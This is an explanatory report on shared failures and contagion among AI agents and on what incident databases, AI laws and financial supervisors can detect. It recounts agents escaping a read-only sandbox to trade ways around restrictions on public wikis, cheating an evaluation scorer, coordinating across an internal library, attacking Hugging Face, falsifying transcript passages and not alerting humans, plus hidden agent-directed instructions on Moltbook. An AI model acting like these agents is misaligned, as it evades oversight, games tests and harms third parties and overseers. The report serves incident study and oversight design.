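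Most of the malicious add-ons in Koi's audit delivered ordinary programs that steal passwords from a user's computer, and these work regardless of which model the agent runs on. The number of listings is a poor measure of the number of victims, since one popular add-on can do more harm than hundreds that are rarely installed. OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, scan published add-ons.

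### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Many of its early members ran on OpenClaw. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which contained private messages, 35,000 email addresses, and access keys for about 1.5 million agents. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed it within hours.

Before then, an outsider could have posted as any agent on the site or changed existing posts, and so placed the same instruction in front of thousands of agents with different owners. The open database also makes Moltbook's early posts poor evidence of how agents behave, because nobody can be sure that an agent wrote them.

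The 1.5 million figure refers to registrations, and Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, observed 27,269 active agents over nine days in January and February, less than 2% of the registered number. More than half of their 137,485 posts were connected with schemes to push up the price of a cryptocurrency. The paper also counted over 25,000 leaks of passwords, keys and similar secrets.

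Simula Research Laboratory in Norway searched 19,802 posts for hidden instructions aimed at other agents and found them in 506, or 2.6%. An agent that read 100 posts chosen at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one. The 2.6% figure measures only attempts, not how many agents read the posts, how many obeyed, or whether any repeated the instructions to others.

### Agents on a German wiki

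In spring 2026, OpenAI gave agents time-limited web research tasks. The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers hosted in Austria, and used it to exchange answers and advice on how to get around restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

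The dates in the table come mainly from *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The date of OpenAI's first known visit comes from *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first post on DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin posting | 0 |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts deleting what looks like spam | 9 |
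| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week | 23 |
| 21 June | An address belonging to OpenAI visits the site | 28 |
| 22 June | Posting stops, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July | 29 |
| 4 September | Outside researchers publish their findings | 103 |

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, reports that the researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts, and *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' figure of 18,000. The first number is a minimum, so it is consistent with the others. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* adds that the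 messages appeared under 3,700 different names. The number of agents may differ, because they named themselves and one could have used several names.

The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI for several reasons. About half the authors had names that suggested a link to the company, and server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither is strong evidence alone, since an agent can call itself anything and Microsoft's cloud has many customers. The timing is more persuasive, because posting stopped the day after a visitor from OpenAI appeared. OpenAI settled the question by acknowledging the episode on 5 September.

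The moderator had noticed the posts three months before the public learned what they were. But a flood of links on an old wiki looks like spam, and the moderator had no reason to connect it with an AI company's tests. OpenAI could make that connection, and Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that company officials had known for weeks but kept quiet. The visit on 21 June suggests that someone at OpenAI may have known for more than ten weeks.

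OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki activity had nothing to do with the break-in at Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a later statement in which OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework.

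Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to choose the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the agents may have been in training, and that training could have rewarded those that used the site, so later agents started out knowing about it. If so, the agents were linked through their model as well as through the website, and a record of their messages would show only the link through the website. OpenAI had not confirmed this explanation when Willison wrote.

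### Other sites, and how many there were

Within days, other researchers were finding similar posts on other sites. On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported 12 or more new sites in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Reuters reported more than 10, which Cornelißen explains was the minimum that all six of its sources agreed on. Individual researchers gave counts of 18, 21 and 23. The team that found DseWiki kept a public list, which had 30 entries on 10 September, including DseWiki itself and sites that volunteers had found.

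The counts differ because the researchers used different rules and were still searching. Most of the finds were small, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The total number of sites is therefore less informative than the few cases with a documented connection. Kenneth DeGraff, one of the researchers, found 391 web addresses in records from a Vanderbilt University link service that exactly matched addresses in the DseWiki posts. So many exact matches would be hard to explain unless the same group of agents had used both.

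DeGraff counted seven affected wikis on the same Austrian server. Agents also published more than 80 almost empty packages on RubyGems, a public library much like PyPI, and used them to store links. These packages did no known harm, but they show that agents can write to a library from which other companies install software.

Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) concluded that this behaviour did not amount to hacking. OpenAI later adopted the term "agent spam" for posts by its models on other people's sites. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that the company had notified dozens of outside organisations by late September. Some of those cases were more serious than spam because agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed passwords. OpenAI also found that agents had sent training and evaluation data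 through outside services.

The research lab Transluce found further activity on government websites, including an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education site. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI. Agents from other companies may have been doing the same things, but none of the published findings shows agents from two companies exchanging messages.

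The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems after reading these reports. According to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026), the foundation found test edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, but no sign that agents had coordinated there. It also found that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of its data query service in May. People and programs that relied on the service could have lost access because of another company's experiment. Agents can therefore affect other users of a shared website through heavy traffic, even if nobody reads what the agents write.

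### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI in early July 2026, when the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal library, which was not designed to keep users apart. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of other agents in the library, and one set up a message board there on the evening of 8 July.

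In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files.

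At first, agents mostly asked each other for help. They soon formed larger projects to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would check how they had found their answers. One agent acted as a coordinator, and others passed on parts of its assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. On 11 July, one of these projects turned into an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

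The software library gave these agents a way to communicate, and the faulty tasks gave many of them the same reason to cheat. A shared model may also have linked them, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to one internal research model. But agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in the same experiments, and giving every agent a different model would not have stopped them from communicating.

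OpenAI had signs of trouble before the attack. In a letter to the company, the US congressman Greg Casar wrote that agents had first crossed its internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI let the evaluations continue each time. Hugging Face published a notice about the intrusion on 16 July. Willison dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack to 19 July, eight days after it began. If that is right, Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to Casar, no agent had alerted a human.

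The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for only six days and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove confidential information, though the investigators wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

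AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Fortune that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. His criticism applies most to what the report leaves out, such as a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The message count is more reliable because the investigators had a copy of the board. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on how they and their AI tools interpreted the transcripts.

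### Whether a prompt worm has escaped the laboratory

To confirm a prompt worm in real use, investigators would have to show that one agent followed an instruction and passed it to a second agent, which also followed it and passed it to a third. No published investigation of these incidents documents such a chain. Prompt worms therefore remain unconfirmed outside the laboratory, although several incidents had some of the necessary features.

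| Incident | What spread or reached many agents | Why it does not confirm a prompt worm |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Nothing spread between agents | The attackers used the stolen keys themselves |
| LiteLLM | Altered software | Ordinary malware, which computers ran as code |
| OpenClaw's registry | Malicious add-ons | No evidence that infected agents passed them on |
| Moltbook | Hidden instructions in posts | No documented chain from agent to agent |
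| DseWiki | Answers and advice | Agents sought out the messages for help with their tasks |
| Hugging Face | Plans, assignments and methods of cheating | No planted instruction that each agent had to copy |

Ordinary malware can also spread by itself, and news reports may call it a worm even when no AI agent is involved. On 5 March 2026, Wikimedia staff accidentally activated a malicious script while reviewing user-written code. *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages*, a forum thread that quotes Wikimedia's statement, records that the script was active for 23 minutes and deleted pages, which Wikimedia later restored. Wikimedia made its sites read-only to stop the script from spreading. A script like this runs in a web browser, so it can spread without a language model following its instructions.

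Moltbook had the best conditions for a real prompt worm. Its agents, which belonged to thousands of people, read each other's posts and could write their own. Some posts contained hidden instructions, but there is no evidence that an agent obeyed one of these and then published it for others. Repeated text on the site would not prove this, because one person can post the same message from many accounts.

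The message boards at OpenAI and on DseWiki are the clearest cases of contagion outside a planned experiment, since agents picked up harmful behaviour from what other agents wrote. At OpenAI, the assignments passed through several agents. But agents changed and divided the work, and they joined because the board helped them with their own goals. A filter that looked for copies of one malicious instruction would have missed most of this. In both cases, as far as anyone has shown, the agents belonged to a single company.

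The lack of a confirmed worm is only weak evidence that none has occurred. DseWiki was public, and its agents posted thousands of messages under names that mentioned OpenAI, yet outsiders took three months to identify them. A worm that moved through private email or company chat would leave far less for outsiders to find. Each owner might see one strange message arrive and another leave, and would need the records of at least two other owners to recognise that the messages formed a chain.

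## What existing reporting and supervision can see

Someone has to hear from both companies to link a fault at one to a fault at the other. Public databases mostly depend on news reports, and laws on AI incidents mainly require reports after serious harm. Financial supervisors know more about shared suppliers, but they only track those that serve banks, insurers and similar firms. Neither the EU nor the UK regime for supervising these suppliers yet covers a company whose main business is developing models.

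### Public incident databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents and uses an AI system to summarise and classify them. Its record of the 3 September 2026 outages, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to the summary, the companies confirmed the disruptions, although early news reports had no confirmation from Google. The record doesn't identify a failed component or a common cause, so it doesn't help determine whether the outages were connected.

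The monitor can also get basic facts wrong. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the agents' activity on DseWiki to May 2023, three years too early. Anyone searching the monitor for incidents shortly before the Hugging Face break-in could miss this one.

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and human editors review them. Its entry on DseWiki, *Incident 1668*, gives the correct starting date, 24 May 2026, and collects two news articles and OpenAI's own account. The editors linked it to an entry about Vanderbilt University's link service, which the same agents appear to have used. The database also suggests related incidents automatically by comparing the wording of entries, but for DseWiki it suggested two incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars and one in which Wikipedia's anti-vandalism software got stuck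 in a loop.

The entry does not name the base model that ran the agents. It lists the implicated AI systems as "DSEWiki and AI agent systems", and DSEWiki is the affected website. A search for incidents involving that model would therefore miss this one.

### Laws that require reports

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, imposes a third.

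| Duty | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that supplies the system | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | December 2027 or August 2028, under a deal reached in May 2026 |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
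| SB 53 | The model's developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |

The high-risk duty was originally due to start in August 2026. Shelby wrote in July that the deal to postpone the main high-risk rules still needed formal adoption. Those rules would not cover the retailer's agent either way, because the Act does not treat answering questions about deliveries as a high-risk use. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so a fault in a hiring model that several employers share could eventually lead to a report.

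The duty on general-purpose models matters more for hidden coupling, because the AI Office could compare reports from competing developers. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines than the Act. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

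Most of the faults described so far would not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A three-hour chatbot outage would rarely qualify for reporting. Even when the harm is serious, the developer may not learn that its model was involved. If a patient fell seriously ill because a pharmacy's agent had stopped mentioning side effects, and the pharmacy blamed its database, the AI Office would receive no report.

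SB 53 has an even higher reporting threshold. Its "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to evade controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can report such incidents too. The state exempts these reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so outside researchers will not be able to use the summaries to match incidents at different companies.

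### Supplier registers in European finance

Financial firms in the EU must report their suppliers and their major faults. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for computing and software services. For the firm's most important functions, the register must also cover significant subcontractors. An insurer that rents its AI claims agent from a software company might therefore have to list the model provider too.

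Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use these registers to identify the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. They designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, through a process described in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). An overseer can inspect a designated company, demand information from it and make recommendations. In some circumstances, a company that doesn't cooperate faces financial penalties.

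The authorities published the list on 18 November 2025, the same day that a fault at Cloudflare cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare was not on the list. *EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, cited that day's outages as a sign of how much firms depend on a wider group of suppliers. It suggested that overseers might reach some unlisted suppliers by examining how designated companies choose their subcontractors.

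Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list either. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but the authorities have set no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that AI developers could eventually be included.

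Incident reports under DORA arrive much faster than those under the AI laws. A financial firm must notify its national authority within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Authorities then share the report with their counterparts in other affected countries. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about one for every five or six firms, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. About a third of these incidents affected more than one country.

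Almost a third of the major ICT-related incidents reported in the EU financial sector in 2025 involved technology suppliers or other outside organisations, according to the Spanish markets regulator CNMV's *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026). That would be roughly 1,000 incidents, but the public cannot tell how many involved the same supplier. Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA* explains that the law requires the authorities to anonymise and aggregate what they publish. Supervisors can see the individual reports, though firms in different countries and sectors still differ in what they report.

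A shared fault can also stay below the reporting threshold, because each firm assesses only its own losses. Suppose one model fails for three hours and 300 insurers lose the use of their claims agents. Together they lose 900 hours of service, but if each considers its own three hours minor, supervisors receive no reports. If 30 of them consider the loss major, supervisors should have 30 notices within about a day and could check the registers for a common supplier.

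*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that its growth is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across several institutions.

### Critical third parties in the UK

The UK designated its first critical third parties in 2026. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that the Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the advice of the financial regulators, who then oversee them jointly. The first four designations took effect on 13 July and covered regional subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury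 designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

None of the nine is a specialist model developer. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the Treasury said oversight would apply only to specific services that the financial system depends on. Designating Google Cloud therefore doesn't automatically bring Gemini under supervision. The government expects the number of designations to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

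The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rule *CTPS 8.1 Initial incident report* requires a designated supplier to report an incident to the regulators and to affected financial firms "as soon as is practicable". Banks therefore don't have to work out the cause from error messages. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says the regime covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. If a cloud failure stopped both the insurer's agent and the retailer's, this rule would entitle only the insurer to a report.

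In a December 2024 consultation, the FCA said that firms' reports on their important suppliers would help it see where firms rely on the same ones. The Bank of England's *PS7/26* contains the final rules, which include a supplier register, replace the three proposed incident reports with one, and provide a single online platform for submissions. The consultation proposed applying the supplier rules only to firms whose failure could do significant harm to consumers or markets, so the register will not cover every firm.

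A regime designed around interruptions can miss a model that keeps running but gives worse answers. UK financial firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption it can withstand, often expressed as a length of time. Shelby gives the example of a bank whose model for assessing loan applicants becomes less accurate when the bank starts serving a new type of customer. The service never goes down, so the bank records no breach.

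The UK rules for designated suppliers could in principle cover a fault that produces wrong answers. The definitions in a Bank of England legal instrument (2024) include a service "not performing as intended as a whole or in part". But someone still has to notice that the answers are wrong. According to Shelby, financial firms often have one department check whether models are accurate and fair and another plan for outages, and the two rarely share a list of the models in use.

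### Voluntary sharing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. That could help when one attack works on several companies' models, because the first company to see it can warn the others. The agreement is less suited to outages, and downstream developers such as the retailer do not receive the members' warnings. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often or how quickly they happen.

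Governments and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in November 2026. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential for preventing "cascading systemic risks". The signatories also "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents with each other and of exploring whether they need a new mechanism for doing so. The text sets no deadlines, names no organisation to receive alerts and does not define which incidents require an alert. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

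Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The list was still open to new members, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face are on both lists. SpaceX, whose data centre failed on 3 September, is on neither, so it would not have promised to use the alert system even if the system had existed then.

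Volunteers can search the internet for stray agents without anyone's permission or cooperation. Within hours of the first report on DseWiki, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases, Axios reported. The agent found sites the report had not mentioned. A group called Swarmchasers formed on the chat service Discord and soon listed at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Volunteers can compare posts from any number of websites, but they see only public pages and usually can't establish which company ran the agents.

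### What each body could have known in two cases

The 3 September outage and the posts on DseWiki are useful tests because much of the evidence is now public. The table shows what each body could have learned under the rules at the time.

| Body | Outage of 3 September 2026 | DseWiki, from 24 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | News reports of the outage, with no shared cause | Nothing until the first news reports on 4 September |
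| EU AI Office | No duty to report unless the outage did serious harm | Probably no duty to report |
| California | No duty to report an ordinary outage | Possibly a confidential report, depending on how the law applies |
| EU financial supervisors | Notices from firms that judged their losses major, mostly within a day | Nothing |
| UK financial regulators | Reports from designated suppliers, if their services to finance failed | Nothing |
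| Frontier Model Forum | Anything its members chose to share | Anything OpenAI chose to share |
| Volunteers | Public status pages and user complaints | The posts themselves, once someone looked |

EU financial supervisors had the best chance of noticing the outage quickly. Claude's problems began during the working day, at about 15:23 Paris time, and ended at about 18:16. A bank that immediately classified the loss of its agent as a major incident would have had to notify its authority that evening. If enough banks had sent notices, supervisors could have seen that the affected banks all used Claude.

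The overseers would have found it harder to trace the fault to Memphis. The registers list suppliers and contracts, not the building that handles each request, and Anthropic's computing arrangements were changing every few months. DORA gave the overseers no direct power to question Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, because none was a designated supplier. They could have questioned Amazon or Google about Claude running on their clouds, but neither had reported any cloud downtime.

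SpaceX and Anthropic probably knew enough that day to determine whether the failures were connected. SpaceX knew that the Memphis site had failed and which tenants it had, and Anthropic knew which of its machines had stopped responding. As far as the public record shows, neither had a legal duty to explain the connection to a supervisor or to the other's customers.

DseWiki was harder for official bodies to see because nobody had lost a service that a regulator monitored, and none of the financial regimes covers hobbyist websites.

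SB 53 might have produced the earliest warning. If the agents' evasion of OpenAI's restrictions met the law's test, and OpenAI discovered it when its visitor reached the site on 21 June, a report to California would have been due by 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Both conditions are uncertain. The evasion may not have met the test, since sharing answers on a wiki did not clearly make a catastrophe more likely. The report would also have been confidential, so it wouldn't have warned Hugging Face directly, but it could have prompted officials to ask OpenAI what else its agents were doing.

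Thomas Larsen, one of the outside researchers who identified the agents, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately. OpenAI was the first to know the agents' names and habits, and the volunteers' quick success afterwards suggests that the traces had been easy to find for anyone with that information.

### Why providers hold details back

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that companies in the AI supply chain withhold what they know about risks mostly to protect commercial secrets. A provider that names its data centres and cloud suppliers also reveals to competitors how much capacity it has and how much it depends on those suppliers. The paper notes that a company may also stay silent because it does not know it has created a risk, or because the risk appears only when another company combines the product with something else.

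Security is another reason, because an attacker who knows which part many agents share knows where to do the most damage. SB 53 lets developers remove details from the safety documents they must publish if this protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why. In the DseWiki case, OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

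These reasons for secrecy apply more strongly to public disclosure than to confidential reports. Publishing the location of a critical data centre may help an attacker, but European supervisors already hold confidential supplier registers from thousands of banks and insurers. The commercial argument for secrecy also has limits, since SpaceX disclosed the price and notice period of its lease to Anthropic once it wanted to sell shares.

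## Proposals for measuring shared failure across companies

Researchers, insurers and government agencies have proposed several ways to combine records that companies now keep separately. Each would reveal only some of the routes by which a fault can spread. In the table, "telemetry" means measurements a system automatically sends about its own operation.

| Proposal | What it would collect | Who would hold it | Routes it could reveal | Trials so far |
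|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency registers and bills of materials | Names and versions of each product's models, tools and suppliers | A regulator, or the product's customers | Common-cause failures and cascades, before they happen | Registers in EU finance; bills of materials for openly published models |
| Correlation tests | Many agents' answers to the same tasks | An independent tester | Common-cause failures in which agents keep answering but make the same mistakes | On models, hardly at all on finished agents |
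| Agent identifiers | A code that links each action to the agent's operator | Operators or a registry | Contagion | Some protocols for use within one organisation |
| Pooled telemetry | Counts of requests and errors for each model version | An industry body, insurers or gateway companies | Common-cause failures and load transfer; cascades if the records name suppliers | Similar schemes in aviation and cyber insurance |
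| Joint exercises | Where traffic goes when many companies drop one provider | The organiser and the providers | Load transfer and cascades | Apparently none for AI agents |

### Lists of what each product contains

An AI bill of materials lists a product's models, tools and suppliers in a format that other software can search. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines describing 50 elements, in seven groups, that these lists should contain. The retailer's list would give the name, version and producer of its base model, the outside APIs its agent calls and the tools it uses. It would also name any earlier model the base model was adapted from, which matters because hidden traits can pass between models with a common ancestor. If the retailer and the pharmacy both gave their lists to a regulator, the regulator could find with a simple search that they used the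 same model.

The search could still miss a shared data centre because the guidelines call for a link to a hardware list, but not for the site or its operator. They are also voluntary, and they warn that a list alone does not make a supply chain secure. Someone has to connect the list to other tools, such as software that checks the listed parts for known flaws.

An agent's components are harder to list than those of ordinary software because an agent can pick up new instructions and tools while running. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would also cover the agent's standing instructions, its initial memory and the tool servers it can reach. Customers of a closed model cannot inspect its files, so the provider would issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific API version. Such a certificate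 would not have exposed the misdirected Claude requests of August 2025.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how completely software can fill in a bill of materials by itself in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They generated these lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. The fields needed to identify a model were always filled in, but the section covering matters such as training data and known limitations was only about 20% complete. Software can therefore produce these lists easily, but it cannot supply facts that a model's publisher never wrote down. The score also counts a wrong entry as complete, and the study covered published models rather than the agents built on them.

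The supplier registers in European finance are the closest thing to a dependency map in regular use, but they take time to compile. According to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*, authorities collected the registers in April and May 2025, about six months before they published their list of critical suppliers. Supplier arrangements can change in that time, as the terms of Anthropic's leases from SpaceX did several times over a similar period in 2026. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* describes an extra data-quality check in 2026, after which some firms might have to resubmit their registers. In Belgium, the 2026 round covered only a limited number of companies, according to FSMA's *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*.

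EU authorities have signalled that they will analyse the registers together with firms' reports of major incidents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. This would link records of who depends on whom to records of what failed. Reporting practices still differ, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026), and the match would be incomplete while they do.

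*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) describes a new survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The 53% figure shows how common outside suppliers are in firms' more important AI systems, but not which firms share a supplier. *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reports that New York's regulators want each bank to find out where several of its critical functions rely on a single provider. A bank can do that from its own records, but it still won't learn which other banks would fail at the same time.

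According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a map of the whole agent population would need to show what share of agents rely on the same models, clouds, tool APIs and data sources, and how much traffic passes between agents. The study says nobody is tracking these figures systematically.

### Testing finished agents on the same tasks

A tester could send the same questions to many companies' agents and record which ones each agent got wrong. Researchers have done this with models, and the audit of pymetrics did something similar with hiring models in use. Finished agents might give different results from the models alone, because each company adds its own instructions, documents and filters. Those additions could make agents on the same model fail on different questions, or make agents on different models fail on the same ones.

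Such a test needs many questions. Suppose two agents each get 10% of answers wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of the questions. If the true rate were 2%, a tester would need about 1,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each agent were wrong only 1% of the time, detecting a similar doubling in the rate of shared errors would take about 100,000 questions. Testers will therefore be tempted to use unusually hard questions, and the results may not apply to an agent's ordinary work.

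*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* offers one possible design. Ross, So and colleagues fitted each model's expected response on one set of scenarios, then measured how the leftover behaviour correlated across models on another set. Testers should publish the size of the errors as well as the correlation, because the correlation alone can make new models look riskier even when the error that averaging cannot remove has fallen. That error is the correlation multiplied by the variance, so if a new generation of models raised the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 but halved the variance from 1 to 0.5, it would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

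The results would also go out of date with each model update, so someone would have to keep repeating the tests. Agents that place orders or move money would need test accounts, which only their developers could provide. Developers who knew which accounts belonged to the tester could make their agents behave better on those accounts.

### Tying an agent's actions to its operator

Registers and correlation tests would do little to trace a harmful message from one agent to another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for such problems, alongside activity logs and real-time monitoring. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) described ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held accountable for them.

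If each post on DseWiki had carried a verified identifier, for example, the moderator would have known three months before outside researchers published their findings that the apparent spam came from OpenAI. A reliable identifier needs a digital signature that only the operator can produce. The operator's network software should add the signature, since an agent that is already evading restrictions might leave it out.

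Identifiers could also help trace the false recall notice from the supplier's agent to the retailer's and then to the courier's. The investigator would still need records from each step, and would learn about a shared model only if the identifier included the model version. A malicious operator could omit the identifier, and someone who stole a company's signing keys could act in its name, much as attackers used the access tokens they stole from Drift.

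*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a global identity system for agents, partly to help investigators after an incident. It argues that current protocols, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent, work within an organisation but do not verify identity when agents from different organisations interact on the open web.

### Three small rises in errors

Pooled telemetry could reveal a fault that no single company would recognise. Suppose a retailer, a pharmacy and a taxi firm each use an AI agent that handles 500 conversations an hour, and staff normally correct 4% of them. At 2 p.m., all three agents begin using a new version of the same model.

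| Company | Errors in a normal hour | Errors from 2 to 3 p.m. | Chance of at least that many in a normal hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 20 | 27 | 1 in 13 |
| Pharmacy | 20 | 28 | 1 in 20 |
| Taxi firm | 20 | 26 | 1 in 9 |
| All three together | 60 | 81 | 1 in 210 |

Each company has an hour this bad at least once a day by chance, so none has a reason to investigate. The three companies' pooled total would be this high by chance about once every nine days. Two such hours in a row would happen by chance about once a week at the retailer, but only once in five years for the pooled total.

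The pooled record also shows that the rises began in the same hour and on the same model version. Suppose it includes three similar companies that were still on the old version and had 59 errors in that hour, when 60 were expected. Their results make other explanations less likely, such as a public holiday when customers everywhere ask harder questions.

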